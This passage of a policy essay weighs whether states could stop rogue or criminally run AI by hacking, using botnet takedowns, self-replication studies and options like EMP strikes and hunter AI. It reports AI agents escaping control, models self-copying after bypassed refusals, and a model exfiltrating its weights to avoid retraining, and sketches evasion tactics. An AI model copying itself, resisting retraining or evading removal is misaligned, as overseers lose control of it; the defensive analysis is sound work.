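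**Hosts that shelter criminals.** Some companies sell server space with the understanding that they will ignore complaints. Their customers are mostly criminals, but an out-of-control AI with money could also rent from them. Police can raid these hosts in cooperative countries, so the hard cases are those in uncooperative countries, which largely overlap with the first category.

Nearly all owners of machines that were hacked without their knowledge would agree to help, but someone has to tell them first. Internet providers can pass on warnings, but this is slow and many people ignore them. Courts have sometimes let police clean such machines remotely, which is itself a form of hacking. The problem is somewhat smaller for rogue AIs, because a leading model will not fit on an ordinary home computer. A hacked company server with several AI processors is a more realistic host, and its owner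 is easier to reach.

When a criminal buys processors and runs downloaded weights in a rented warehouse, no hosting company can shut the system down. If police can find the warehouse and it is in a friendly country, they can get a warrant and seize the equipment. Hackers may not be able to find it if the police can't.

No out-of-control AI has yet fallen into the leftover group. A system would have to copy its weights elsewhere and keep them running before any of the four cases could arise. Models may soon improve enough to do this, and even if few cases arose, they might be very serious. For the next few years, though, most out-of-control systems will probably run on hardware owned by a company with strong reasons to stop them.

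The group is larger for AI run by criminals and will probably grow, though nobody has published a count. Attackers who have seen others lose their Claude accounts have a reason to avoid hosted services. A gang careful enough to work from a country that will not arrest it will probably also download its model. Intruders could reach some of the servers running these models, but the gang could download the same weights again that afternoon. Deleting them would therefore do little harm to the gang unless the intruders also found something harder to replace, such as its money, its stolen data or the names of its members.

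## How well do cyber takedowns of criminal networks work?

No government has announced that it broke into computers to stop an AI system, so the best evidence for the third premise, that a state could do this successfully, comes from takedowns of criminal networks. A takedown is an operation that disables a hostile network or service by court order, cooperation, seizure or hacking. The usual target is a botnet, though police and intelligence agencies have also targeted companies that rent servers to criminals. One of these networks was running again within a day, and another stayed offline for about ten months.

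### The steps of a takedown

A botnet consists of infected machines, or bots, and a much smaller number of control servers. The malware (hostile software) on each bot contacts a control server from time to time to collect instructions, updates and a fresh list of server addresses. Criminals can manage a million computers this way. Most takedowns exploit this same contact, because a bot will generally run whatever the server sends, no matter who controls the server.

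Investigators begin by mapping the control servers. They can write a program that imitates a bot and record which servers respond. The security firm Intel 471 used this method to watch a botnet called TrickBot. Its *Recent Trickbot disruption operation likely to have only short-term impact* (2020) counts 579 addresses that the operators had listed as control servers over about ten weeks, of which the firm could confirm only 60 as working.

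The next step is to take the servers over or cut them off. A court can order a hosting company to disconnect a server or hand it over, police can raid the building, and hackers can break in. Whoever takes over a server can then send the bots a command to delete the malware, or a file that stops them from contacting the criminals. Agencies normally test this on their own machines first, because a faulty command could damage thousands of innocent people's computers.

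Finally, someone has to notify the owners of the infected machines. Deleting malware usually leaves open the security hole it came through, and most owners never knew they had a problem.

### TrickBot and US Cyber Command

The attack on TrickBot is the closest case to what advocates of offensive tools have in mind. TrickBot was a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that had infected millions of machines and often spread ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. On 22 September 2020, TrickBot's own control servers began sending infected computers a false configuration. It gave the control server's address as 127.0.0.1, which every computer uses to mean itself, so computers that accepted it could no longer reach the criminals. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2020) reported that someone with inside access had sent the configuration and had also added millions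 of fake victims to the botnet's database.

The operators started restoring their servers that same day. Intel 471 thought the operators had probably lost several thousand bots. The attacker tried the same attack again on 1 October. According to TechTarget's *After a brief pause, Trickbot rebounds from takedown efforts*, the security firm CrowdStrike counted almost 10,000 downloads of the false configuration across the operation but described the result as a short-term setback.

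Four unnamed US officials told the Washington Post that the attacker was US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. Chesney (2020) writes in *Persistently Engaging TrickBot* that this was apparently the first time Cyber Command had disrupted a non-state group outside a war. The officials wanted to distract TrickBot's operators for a while and did not expect to destroy TrickBot itself. The Post suggested that the aim was to protect the coming presidential election. The operation may have worked by that modest standard.

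Microsoft acted separately against TrickBot, using a court order against servers in the United States. On 12 October, the day Microsoft announced this, Intel 471 found 19 control servers still working and saw no significant effect. It was too early to judge the result, and on 20 October Microsoft reported that it had disabled 120 of the 128 servers it had identified. But the operators kept adding more. Intel 471's *That was quick* describes a repaired server list with fifteen new addresses and two old ones. TrickBot could also fall back on Tor, a network that hides where a server is, and on a decentralised address system that is hard to disable by court order because no single company controls it.

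The gang also still had passwords and financial data stolen from more than 2.7 million systems, Alex Holden told KrebsOnSecurity. Holden, whose firm Hold Security was monitoring the gang, said its ransomware business was nearly back to normal. Some members were talking about recovering their losses by raising ransom demands from about 10% of a victim's annual revenue to 100% or 150%. They may not have meant it, but it shows how a failed takedown could make things worse for victims.

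### Police takeovers

Police did better against Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to install other malware. The Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports that foreign police, working with the FBI, got into Emotet servers abroad and found the addresses of about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected since April 2020. They replaced the malware on those servers with their own file, which the infected computers downloaded during a routine update. The file cut the computers off from Emotet's operators but did not remove any ransomware or password stealers that Emotet had already installed.

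Much of the Emotet operation consisted of notifying companies and governments. The FBI notified more than 20 American hosting companies, and its attachés contacted the authorities in more than 50 countries. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) credits eight countries with the joint action, all of which were willing to use police powers on servers in their own territory.

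Police took over the Emotet botnet in 2021, and it stayed down for about ten months. In November 2021 its operators began to rebuild it by installing new copies on machines already infected with TrickBot, a botnet that Cyber Command had disrupted in 2020.

Lumma, malware that criminals rented to steal passwords, came back sooner. Microsoft counted more than 394,000 infected Windows computers in the two months before the takedown. In May 2025, under a US court order and alongside the Justice Department, Microsoft seized or blocked about 2,300 web addresses that the malware depended on. By July, security researchers saw Lumma close to its earlier level. The main developer, whom Microsoft places in Russia, was still free and could register new addresses.

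In March 2026 the US government moved against four botnets, including Aisuru and Kimwolf, that had been flooding websites and networks with junk traffic. *US shuts down four botnets responsible for record breaking cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the attacks had hit addresses owned by the Defense Department. Although the military was a victim, the publicly announced response was a legal one. The department's criminal investigators used warrants to seize US-registered web addresses and virtual servers, with help from nearly two dozen technology companies.

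None of these operations targeted a criminal service run by an AI. The nearest equivalent is probably Microsoft's December 2024 civil case against a group that used stolen customer credentials to sell access to Microsoft's hosted AI models. A court let Microsoft seize the group's website, and Microsoft didn't need to hack anything because it controlled the models.

### Cleaning other people's computers

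Sometimes seizing a server doesn't help, because the malware is on the victims' own machines. The FBI has repeatedly accessed such machines with a judge's permission but without the owners' consent.

In April 2021, the FBI removed web shells that hackers had left on servers running Microsoft Exchange, a program that companies use for email. Web shells are small implants that let an intruder run commands on a server over the web. The hackers had exploited flaws in Exchange that Microsoft disclosed on 2 March. Most owners removed the shells themselves, but hundreds remained. According to the Justice Department (2021), the FBI sent a command through each remaining shell that made the server delete it. An FBI notice (2021) includes an example of the command, which is one line long.

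The FBI did not repair the flaws or look for anything else the hackers had installed. NetSec.news' *FBI Removes Malicious Web Shells from Hundreds of Corporate Exchange Servers* (2021) says the operation was probably the first of its kind since 2016, when a change to Rule 41, the federal rule on search warrants, allowed courts to approve removing malware from computers in a botnet.

The KV botnet belonged to Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers who were breaking into American power, water and transport systems. The group sent its traffic through hundreds of American home and small-office routers to hide that it came from China. In December 2023, FBI agents sent commands to these routers that uninstalled the malware and blocked contact with the botnet (SecureWorld, 2024). According to the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal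 hacking*, restarting a router would undo this protection and leave the router open to reinfection. Most of the routers were too old to receive security updates, so the only lasting fix was to replace them. Security researchers reported in November 2024 that the group was rebuilding the network.

PlugX, malware that another group of Chinese state hackers had used for about a decade, seems to have been the cleanest removal. The French security firm Sekoia found the server controlling it in September 2023, and French police had control of the infrastructure by July 2024, according to Courthouse News. (Sekoia had acquired the server's internet address for seven dollars.) The malware had a built-in command to delete itself. The FBI tested the command, obtained nine warrants between August 2024 and January 2025, and, according to the Justice Department, removed PlugX from about 4,258 American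 computers and networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* reports that a parallel effort in ten countries sent 59,475 clean-up commands to 5,539 addresses. The commands presumably outnumbered the addresses because some computers shared an address or needed more than one attempt.

The PlugX hackers do not appear to have been defending the network, which helped. When the FBI took apart another Chinese group's botnet of more than 200,000 cameras, routers and video recorders in September 2024, the operators tried to stop it by flooding the FBI's servers with traffic, but failed, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*.

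### Zservers

Zservers, based in the Russian city of Barnaul, was a "bulletproof" host, meaning it knowingly served criminals. Its machines held data stolen in 2022 from Medibank, an Australian health insurer. The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, hacked Zservers. According to the foreword of the agency's *Annual Cyber Threat Report 2024–2025* (2025), the operation disrupted the infrastructure holding the stolen data, and "preceded and enabled" sanctions on the company in February 2025.

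*ASD's Latest Operation* (Uren, 2023) explains that a 2018 amendment to Australia's Intelligence Services Act gives the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) legal authority to disrupt cybercrime by people outside the country. ASD's *Offensive cyber* adds that each operation needs explicit government authorisation, but not a judge's warrant.

It is hard to tell how much the hacking achieved. Powell's *ASD leads global strike on cyber crooks* reports an interview in which the agency's head, Abigail Bradshaw, called it one of the agency's longest and most complex offensive operations. (The article mistakes the name Zservers for a type of mainframe computer, so its technical details should be treated with some caution.) The published figure is for servers seized in an ordinary police raid. Dutch police entered a site in Amsterdam and physically took the servers offline after a year-long investigation,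 reports ITPro's *The Zservers takedown is another big win for law enforcement*. Intel 471's *Zservers* (2025) puts the number seized at 127. Nobody has published a measurement of how quickly Zservers' customers found another host.

### How the cases compare

| Takedown | Legal authority | Scale | Means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrickBot, Cyber Command (2020) | Military | Almost 10,000 downloads of the false configuration | False instructions from TrickBot's own servers | Recovery began the same day |
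| TrickBot, Microsoft (2020) | Civil court order | 120 of 128 known servers | Hosts disconnected the servers | Operators kept adding servers |
| Emotet (2021) | Warrants and foreign police powers | About 1.6 million computers | Police file sent through the botnet's updates | Back after about ten months |
| Exchange web shells (2021) | Search warrant | Hundreds of servers | Delete command sent through the web shells | Shells gone, but flaws left unrepaired |
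| KV botnet (2023) | Court order | Hundreds of routers | Commands sent to the routers | Rebuilding reported eleven months later |
| PlugX (2024 to 2025) | Nine US warrants, French police powers | About 4,258 US computers and networks | The malware's own delete command | No published recovery figure |
| Zservers (2025) | Intelligence law, Dutch police powers | 127 servers seized | Hacking, sanctions and a raid | No published recovery figure |
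| Lumma (2025) | US court orders | More than 394,000 computers | Seizure of web addresses | Near its earlier level within two months |
| Aisuru, Kimwolf and two others (2026) | Seizure warrants | Four botnets | Seizure of web addresses and servers | No published recovery figure |

The figures in the third column measure different things, so they cannot be used to determine which operation was the most effective. Most also come from the agencies or companies that carried out the takedown, which have an interest in reporting large numbers. Intel 471, an outside firm, measured TrickBot more independently and found one of the weakest results in the table. Operations known mainly from official announcements might look less successful if outsiders had tracked them as closely.

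The networks that returned (TrickBot, Emotet, Lumma and the KV botnet) all had operators who were still free and still had a use for the network. Intel 471 judged in 2020 that TrickBot was unlikely to go away without successful police action against its operators, and that they could rebuild it with new infections even if someone cleaned every existing bot.

According to Uren, the Australian Signals Directorate wanted to stop malware that criminals were using to defraud Australians during the pandemic. It bought a copy for a few thousand dollars and found a flaw it could have used to disable the malware, but it worried that the seller would soon recover. It therefore disrupted the malware and used the failure to ruin the seller's reputation on criminal forums, since customers are harder to replace than code.

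### Which operations needed a secret exploit?

It matters which takedowns depended on an exploit, because an exploit for widely used software can be used against any computer that runs it, whereas a seizure warrant for one server can't be used against another.

Most of these takedowns did not need secret software flaws. Police and companies stopped Lumma and the four botnets of 2026 with court orders. Emotet's bots downloaded the police file themselves, the web shells on Exchange servers accepted the FBI's command, and PlugX had a built-in delete function. The FBI could safely publish its Exchange command because it worked only on servers that already had that web shell. The official announcement of the KV operation leaves out how the commands reached the routers, but the routers no longer received security updates, so publicly known flaws would probably have been enough.

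In the two remaining cases, Cyber Command's attack on TrickBot and the Australian part of the Zservers operation, the agencies have not explained how they got in. They may have stolen a password or found a flaw in software that the criminals wrote themselves, neither of which would be much use against other targets. They may instead have used a flaw in a common server operating system, which could work against many other targets. Both operations were run by the military or an intelligence agency, which is probably not a coincidence. There may be more like them that remain secret, so the public record probably overstates how often governments manage without exploits.

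An agency can reuse a trained team as well as its exploits. During the battle for Mosul, which began in 2016, the Australian Signals Directorate used several pieces of disruptive software to cut off Islamic State fighters' internet access. According to Uren, some fighters learned to reverse the effect of one of these, and the agency's staff quickly built a version whose effect was practically permanent. An operator credited their many years of experience building such tools. The agency's *ASD Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) states that it "continued to pivot its offensive cyber capabilities" towards foreign criminals. The team moved from a military enemy to a criminal one without much difficulty. The Mosul case also weakens the fourth premise a little, since a team like this can build some of what it needs during the operation.

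### What carries over to AI

The recovery times above are a reasonable guide to criminally operated AI, since a gang that stays free can rent new servers much as the Lumma developer could register new web addresses. They probably understate how long a takedown of an out-of-control AI would last. Emotet came back because people wanted it back, but a rogue AI that nobody wanted to run would probably stay deleted once officials had removed every copy. Removing every copy is harder than what a botnet takedown requires, since a botnet takedown can succeed for months while many machines remain infected.

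Getting control of an AI's copies would often be harder than getting control of bots, and the methods with the best record against botnets may be the least available against an out-of-control AI. A gang that uses AI agents has to send them instructions and collect the results, so investigators might find a control server that they could take over in the usual way. An out-of-control AI has no operator giving it orders. Its copies might communicate with each other, as OpenAI's agents did through their message board in July 2026, and an intruder could post false messages there. A bot runs whatever its server sends, but a capable model could notice that a message was odd or demand a digital signature that the intruder could not forge. Officials would then have to get into the host computers themselves, which would usually require an exploit if the owners refused access.

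The hardware that AI needs could make rogue deployments easier to take down than botnets. Emotet could run on almost any Windows computer and the KV botnet on an old router, but a leading AI model could not, so investigators would have far fewer places to search. The Australian Signals Directorate's *"Bulletproof" hosting providers* (2025) explains that many criminal hosts resell or lease servers from legitimate hosting firms and data centres. This is likely to be even more common with AI processors, which a small criminal host would struggle to buy in quantity, so investigators may find a legitimate supplier that will respond to their requests.

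Cheap devices could still help a rogue AI hide its real servers. The operators of Aisuru and Kimwolf rented out the internet addresses of infected devices, so that a customer's traffic seemed to come from somebody's home. A rogue AI with some money could rent such addresses too. The techniques that police already use would work against the relays, since the relays would be ordinary botnets.

Slowness is a serious weakness of these takedowns. The FBI acted on the Exchange web shells six weeks after Microsoft disclosed the flaws. The router operation came seven months after American agencies publicly warned about Volt Typhoon's hacking in May 2023. The first American warrant for PlugX came about eleven months after Sekoia discovered the control server. By comparison, OpenAI's agents were loose for less than two weeks in July 2026. Much of the delay probably came from legal work, testing and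 coordination between countries, which a larger stock of exploits would not shorten. Governments could prepare model warrants and agreements with their allies in advance, at little cost and without creating a weapon.

A capable AI could also react while the operation was under way. The malware on a bot cannot do this, but its human operators can, and TrickBot's operators began repairs within a day. An AI watching its own servers might respond in minutes by changing passwords, blocking the intruder or starting copies elsewhere. Copying would be harder for a large model, because its weights can take up hundreds of gigabytes and the destination needs suitable processors. Still, officials might not be able to remove copies faster than the AI made new ones, so they would at least want to strike every known copy at the same moment. The botnet takedowns did not have to do this. Emotet's bots each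 picked up the police file when they next checked for an update, and PlugX's removal took months.

Testing would also be harder against a rogue AI. The FBI could try out its commands because every infected router of a given model behaved in much the same way. A rogue AI might have set up each of its servers differently, and government operators who had to improvise on a hospital's hacked server would have no safe copy to practise on.

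## What if an AI had copied itself around the world?

The strongest case for building special tools is an AI that copies itself faster than officials can remove the copies. Suppose it were running on thousands of machines in dozens of countries. Most of the owners would not know they were hosting an AI, and some of their governments would not respond to requests for help. OpenAI could switch off its own agents in July 2026, but no single company could switch off an AI like this, so a tool that followed it from machine to machine would look much more useful than it did then.

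No AI has spread this way. The relevant questions are how close current systems are to doing so and whether a state could do much about it if one did.

### What such an AI would need

In 2024, the evaluation group METR described this threat as "rogue replication", meaning agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. Such an AI would have to do several difficult things at once for months.

The AI would need a steady supply of machines with AI processors, because owners and hosting companies would keep taking back the ones it was using. To rent more, it would have to earn or steal money and spend it through companies that can freeze its accounts. Breaking into machines would be cheaper, but their owners might notice that an expensive processor was suddenly busy.

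A thousand copies working separately would waste effort on the same targets, so they would need to coordinate, and investigators could look for the messages they exchanged. The copies would also have to avoid notice and keep spares where investigators could not find them by tracing the active ones. The AI would have to adapt as defenders closed the holes it was using. Retraining a large model takes far more hardware than running one, so at first it could probably adapt only by writing better tools and instructions for itself.

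Every extra copy gives the AI more capacity, but it also gives somebody another chance to find a copy, study it and learn to recognise the rest. An AI that wanted to stay hidden might therefore have to grow slowly.

Criminals could meet several of these needs for an AI by passing identity checks, laundering money, and restarting the system after a raid. A self-copying AI backed by a gang is therefore easier to imagine in the near future than one with no human help. Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* (2026) similarly worried less about uncontrolled AI than about criminals using agents to automate familiar hacking techniques.

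### Can AI systems already copy themselves?

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a set of tests called RepliBench. It splits self-replication into four skills: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, installing them on new machines, and persisting there. The best performer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when given ten tries at each task. Ten tries is generous, since an AI outside the test might get only one chance to fool a bank. RepliBench also tested each skill separately, so a model could do well without completing the whole sequence.

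According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), success rates on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, then tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They put an agent on one machine and a website with a planted security flaw on another, and told the agent to break into the second machine and install a working copy of an AI model. The agent had to find the flaw, use it to steal a password, take full control of the machine, transfer the weights, and start the model. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

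The Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models copied Qwen's weights because they cannot access their own, which stay on their developers' servers.

| Model | Runs refused | Working copies in the other runs | Weights copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0 | 2 of 36 (6%) | Qwen's |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 | 6 of 37 (16%) | Qwen's |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 29 of 36 (81%) | Qwen's |
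| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 of 47 (0%) | Qwen's |
| GPT-5.1 | 42 | 0 of 85 (0%) | Qwen's |
| GPT-5.4 | 46 | 12 of 36 (33%) | Qwen's |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 77 | 9 of 47 (19%) | Its own |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0 | 4 of 31 (13%) | Its own |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11 | 16 of 48 (33%) | Its own |

Claude rose from 6% to 81% in the nine months between Opus 4 (May 2025) and Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The refusals are not very reassuring, because Air and colleagues could often get round them by describing the task as a hacking competition or a safety test, and anyone with a copy of the weights can train the model not to refuse.

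The main difficulty came after breaking in. The larger Qwen model took full control of the target in 64% of the runs it didn't refuse, but produced a working copy in only 19%. Many of the later failures had mundane causes, such as a file transfer timing out or an agent running out of working memory. Better software around the model could probably prevent some of these failures, even if the model itself didn't improve.

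The copies could also make copies. In one demonstration, Air and colleagues gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. The model broke into a machine in the United States and installed itself there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. It was one successful run. When the researchers measured a similar hands-off version with the larger Qwen model, only 2 of 32 attempts produced a working copy.

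The targets were also easy to hack. Each website had one simple flaw and no defences, and it stored a password where an intruder could find it, which real websites rarely do. The researchers told the agent which machine to attack and made sure it had suitable processors. They think the main obstacle to an AI spreading on the open Internet is probably finding such machines that are both reachable and poorly defended. A security expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* said that malware has copied itself for decades, but that as far as he knew nobody had done this in the wild with a language model running on the hacked machines.

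The July escape suggests that poor hacking skill will not hold back self-copying for long. OpenAI's agents, which ran on newer models than those in Palisade's test, got administrator-level access at a real company that had security staff. They did not copy their weights anywhere, and nothing suggests that doing so was one of their goals.

The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* (2026) points out that Palisade tested whether a model could copy itself, but not whether it would do so unprompted. The UK AI Security Institute has reported no spontaneous attempts in its tests, but other researchers have provoked some. In one 2024 experiment, they trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When it then had an opportunity to copy out its own weights, it did so in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5%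 without that training. An AI operated by criminals would not need to act unprompted, because they could instruct it to copy itself.

AI companies have given self-replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic dropped it in 2026 from the capabilities that trigger stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release.

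All of these experiments copy a file, so each copy is identical to the original. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) instead explores whether a model can write the code and training material to build new models from scratch. Its first experiments use models with about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters (the learned numbers in the weights file), whereas modern models have billions. If large models could ever do this cheaply, a search for one known weights file would miss the new models. For now, the cost of training makes copying the more realistic threat.

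Even taken together, these results fall far short of an AI that has spread around the world. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that evidence for one step in such a scenario does not automatically support the others. There is now good evidence that an AI can copy itself, fairly good evidence that it can hack, and very little evidence that it can earn enough to cover its costs and stay hidden for months.

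### Growth against removal

Some simple arithmetic shows why a spreading AI would be so much harder to deal with than a large but static one. Suppose the number of copies doubles every 10 days. (This figure is only for illustration.) The growth rate *g* is then ln 2 ÷ 10, or about 6.9% a day with continuous compounding. If defenders remove a constant share *r* of the copies each day, a population that starts at N₀ reaches, after *t* days,

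N(t) = N₀ × e^((g − r)t).

Even if defenders removed 5% of all copies every day, the population would grow by about 1.9% a day and double every 36 days. To shrink it, they would have to remove more than 6.9% a day. If they removed 10%, the number of copies would halve about every 23 days, and getting from 1,000 copies to one would take more than seven months.

In other words, defenders reach the threshold if they find and delete half of all copies within ten days of their creation. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant, which found that companies took a median of ten days to detect an intruder. If companies noticed an AI about as fast as they notice other intruders, and deleted it at once, removal would almost exactly cancel growth. The doubling time is made up, so the match is a coincidence, but it shows that fairly small improvements in detection could matter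 a lot.

A government might prefer one big operation to months of steady work. If it removed 99% of the copies in a day, the survivors would need about 6.6 doublings, or about 66 days, to recover. Recovery would take about 33 days if it removed 90%, and about 100 days if it removed 99.9%. A 66-day delay would be better than Cyber Command's result against TrickBot, whose operators began recovering the same day, but worse than the ten months that police gained against Emotet. The value of the delay depends on how defenders use it. Two months is long enough to repair a widely used program and warn many owners, but if nobody did either, the government would have to repeat the operation.

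The biggest thing missing from this model is hardware. In Palisade's test, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. If every copy made another one each hour, a single copy would become almost 17 million within a day. Each would need at least one expensive processor on a machine that the AI could rent or break into, and there are nowhere near that many such machines. Once the AI had used up the easy targets, copying speed would hardly matter, and growth would depend on how fast it could find more. The Decoder reports that Palisade also built a public simulator of how agents might spread if they could hack real systems as effectively as they hacked its test machines. For the same reason, the simulator's results are better read as an illustration than a forecast.

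A ceiling on hardware changes the answer quite a lot. Let K be the number of machines the AI could possibly use, and let growth slow down as it fills them:

dN/dt = gN(1 − N/K) − rN.

The population now settles at K(1 − r/g). With the same growth rate and the same 5% daily removal, this comes to about 28% of K. The effort that failed before now contains the AI but does not get rid of it. Defenders can also lower K, and halving it halves the size at which the population settles. Repairing a machine's security flaw lowers K by putting the machine out of the AI's reach for good. If defenders delete a copy but leave the flaw, as the FBI left the flaws on the Exchange servers, another copy can take its place.

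The model also treats every copy as equally easy to remove, but defenders would quickly clear the copies in helpful countries and be left with those in places where nobody was removing them. If just 1% of the copies were in such places, removing all the others would amount to the 99% operation described above, and the AI could be back to its original size 66 days later.

Other omitted factors favour the defenders. Identical copies behave alike and share weaknesses, so learning to recognise one could expose hundreds at once. An AI also can't copy itself as fast if it needs to hide the copies.

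### Nuclear explosions in space

Vermeer considers what the United States could do, alone and at short notice, against an AI that had already spread around the world and threatened imminent catastrophe. The options he considers in detail are all extreme. He leaves out cutting power to particular data centres because it is too local, and bombing power stations or computing sites because it would be hard to do on a global scale.

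One option is to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that creates sudden high voltages in wires and circuits. At full strength, the pulse could put 500 volts across a piece of metal one centimetre long, enough to destroy small components. Borders and firewalls would not stop the pulse, and the AI could not patch itself against it.

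But the pulse is at or near full strength only over a fairly small area. Vermeer estimates that a single explosion would deliver more than 75% of the peak strength to around 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A bigger bomb does not help much, because the peak strength levels off. The detonations would also have to be spaced out to let the atmosphere recover between them, and nobody knows how long that would take.

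He argues that this would be worth doing only if four things were true. The pulse would have to damage enough of the electronics the AI uses, and there would have to be enough suitable warheads and missiles. The damage would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight it. Other nuclear powers would also have to not retaliate against what would look exactly like a first strike.

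He doubts that all four would hold. A metal-sided building without windows cuts the pulse to about a tenth of its strength, and the large buildings that house AI processors may be among the better protected targets. The power grid is more exposed, so the pulse might black out hospitals and homes while leaving many of the processors intact. Those processors would eventually stop without electricity, but the blackout would also stop the people trying to find them. If officials knew where the important data centres were, they could cut the power to those instead.

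### Shutting down the Internet

A less destructive idea is to cut the AI's copies off from each other and from new machines. The Internet has no central switch, and Vermeer looks at three places where a government might try to create one.

The first is routing, the system by which the Internet's many separate networks continually tell each other which addresses they can reach. If the few very large companies that connect the rest all withdrew their announcements at once, most of the Internet would become unreachable. To cause this, the US government would have to gain control of nearly all these companies at the same time, and most are probably based abroad. Monitoring systems might also treat the withdrawal as a fault and reverse it. A newer, cryptographically signed version of the routing system would be easier to sabotage from the centre, but few networks have adopted it.

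The domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses so that people don't have to remember the numbers, is a more promising target. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. If all the root servers went down, stored records would keep many names working for a while, and most lookups would fail after about a day. But a capable AI could save the numerical addresses and use them directly.

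The third option is to disconnect the cables. Networks meet at more than a thousand exchange points, and undersea cables carry nearly all the traffic between continents. Disabling the busiest 10 to 20 exchanges and the main groups of cables would disrupt most internet traffic. The rest would still travel over satellites and private links built by large companies. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and near-unanimous agreement between governments.

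A more basic problem with all three methods is that they would slow the AI down without deleting it. In the earlier arithmetic, a shutdown lowers *g* but doesn't remove existing copies. If it stopped all growth for two weeks while defenders kept removing 5% of copies a day, the number of copies would fall by about half, then take roughly five weeks to recover after the Internet came back. Even this is optimistic, because defenders use the Internet to warn owners, compare evidence and send out repairs, and Vermeer notes that they would have to coordinate without it. The shutdown might reduce *r* more than *g*.

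A shutdown would also disrupt power stations, payment systems and emergency services. A country could make one more bearable by preparing, but no country seems close to being ready for two weeks offline.

### Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI

Vermeer's last option is to fight the AI with other software. He thinks this is more likely to work than the others, though still highly speculative.

One version is "digital vermin", an idea he credits to his colleague Edward Geist. These programs would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the processors with pointless calculations, to leave the rogue AI nothing to run on. Criminals already do something similar when they infect computers to mine cryptocurrency. In the model above, the vermin would lower K, the number of machines available to the AI.

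The vermin would have to break into machines and adapt to each new one. Vermeer thinks it's reasonable to assume they could break in, since a world with this kind of rogue AI would already have software that can hack. He is less sure that they could adapt fast enough to keep up with an intelligent opponent trying to delete them. Ideally they would have a kill switch, but he treats this as optional because the rogue AI might find it and use it. Without one, governments would be releasing self-modifying, self-spreading programs that nobody could turn off. They would also be taking processors away from hospitals, banks and everyone else using them. This is hard to justify except against an AI that was about to do something much worse.

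Hunter/killer AI would be more selective, deleting the rogue AI from each machine and ideally leaving everything else alone. The restrictions that keep the hunter under human control might also make it lose, but if its makers remove them, they may end up with two rogue AIs. Another AI could supervise the hunter, but this is also a restriction and might weaken it in the same way. Vermeer replies that the hunter could have far more computing power than the rogue AI, which might be enough for it to win despite these restrictions.

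This reply is only partly convincing. More computing power would help the hunter look for security flaws, rehearse attacks and pursue many copies at once. But the hunter would have to break into machines that the rogue AI already controlled and could defend. The rogue AI could repair the flaw it had used to enter, as some human hackers do to keep out competitors. Vermeer acknowledges that his options assume the rogue AI has not protected its machines in this way. If a machine had no usable flaw, extra computing power might not help the hunter break in.

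The dilemma may also be less severe than it looks, because some restrictions would hinder a hunter much less than others. Making it wait for human approval at every machine would slow it down a lot. Limiting it to deleting files that match a particular set of weights would hinder it very little, at least until the rogue AI disguised or altered its weights. A program that did only this might hardly need to be an AI. It would be closer to the removal commands that the FBI sent to PlugX and the KV botnet, and it would work best against copies that did not fight back. A free-ranging hunter would be needed only against an AI that resisted cleverly, which is also when the hunter's makers would have most reason to fear losing control of it.

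The options also conflict. Vermeer suggests using them in layers, with tool AI first, then an Internet shutdown, and nuclear pulses as a last resort. The order matters because the tool AI travels over the same networks as the rogue AI. Once the Internet was down, the tool AI could no longer reach most of the copies it had missed.

### Could a state still stop it by hacking?

The third premise was that a state could stop a rogue deployment by breaking into the computers it runs on. For an AI that has copied itself around the world, this is probably false if stopping it means removing every copy. Nobody has a tool that could remove them all, and the proposals for one depend on defeating an AI whose abilities nobody knows.

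Advocates can make the more modest claim that state hackers could help stop the spread without having to do it alone, which is harder to dismiss. Suppose that owners and hosting companies were removing 5% of the copies a day and state hackers could remove another 3%. In the first model, the hackers' contribution would turn a population that doubles every 36 days into one that halves every 65. They could also concentrate on the countries and hosts that refuse to help, where even a small surviving group would be enough to start the growth again.

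In most places, though, there are easier ways to find the extra 3%. Warning the owner of a hacked server sooner removes a copy just as well as an intrusion does, and an owner who repairs the flaw also removes a hiding place. Hacking has no obvious substitute in places that ignore such warnings. Hacking only in those places is a much smaller job than chasing an AI around the world, but it means entering computers in countries that have not agreed to it.

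If the number of copies doubles every ten days, a government that responds a month late will face eight times as many. This is a reason to have tools and people ready in advance (the fourth premise). It is an equally good reason to spend the money on detection, because a government can't use its tools against an AI that nobody has noticed.

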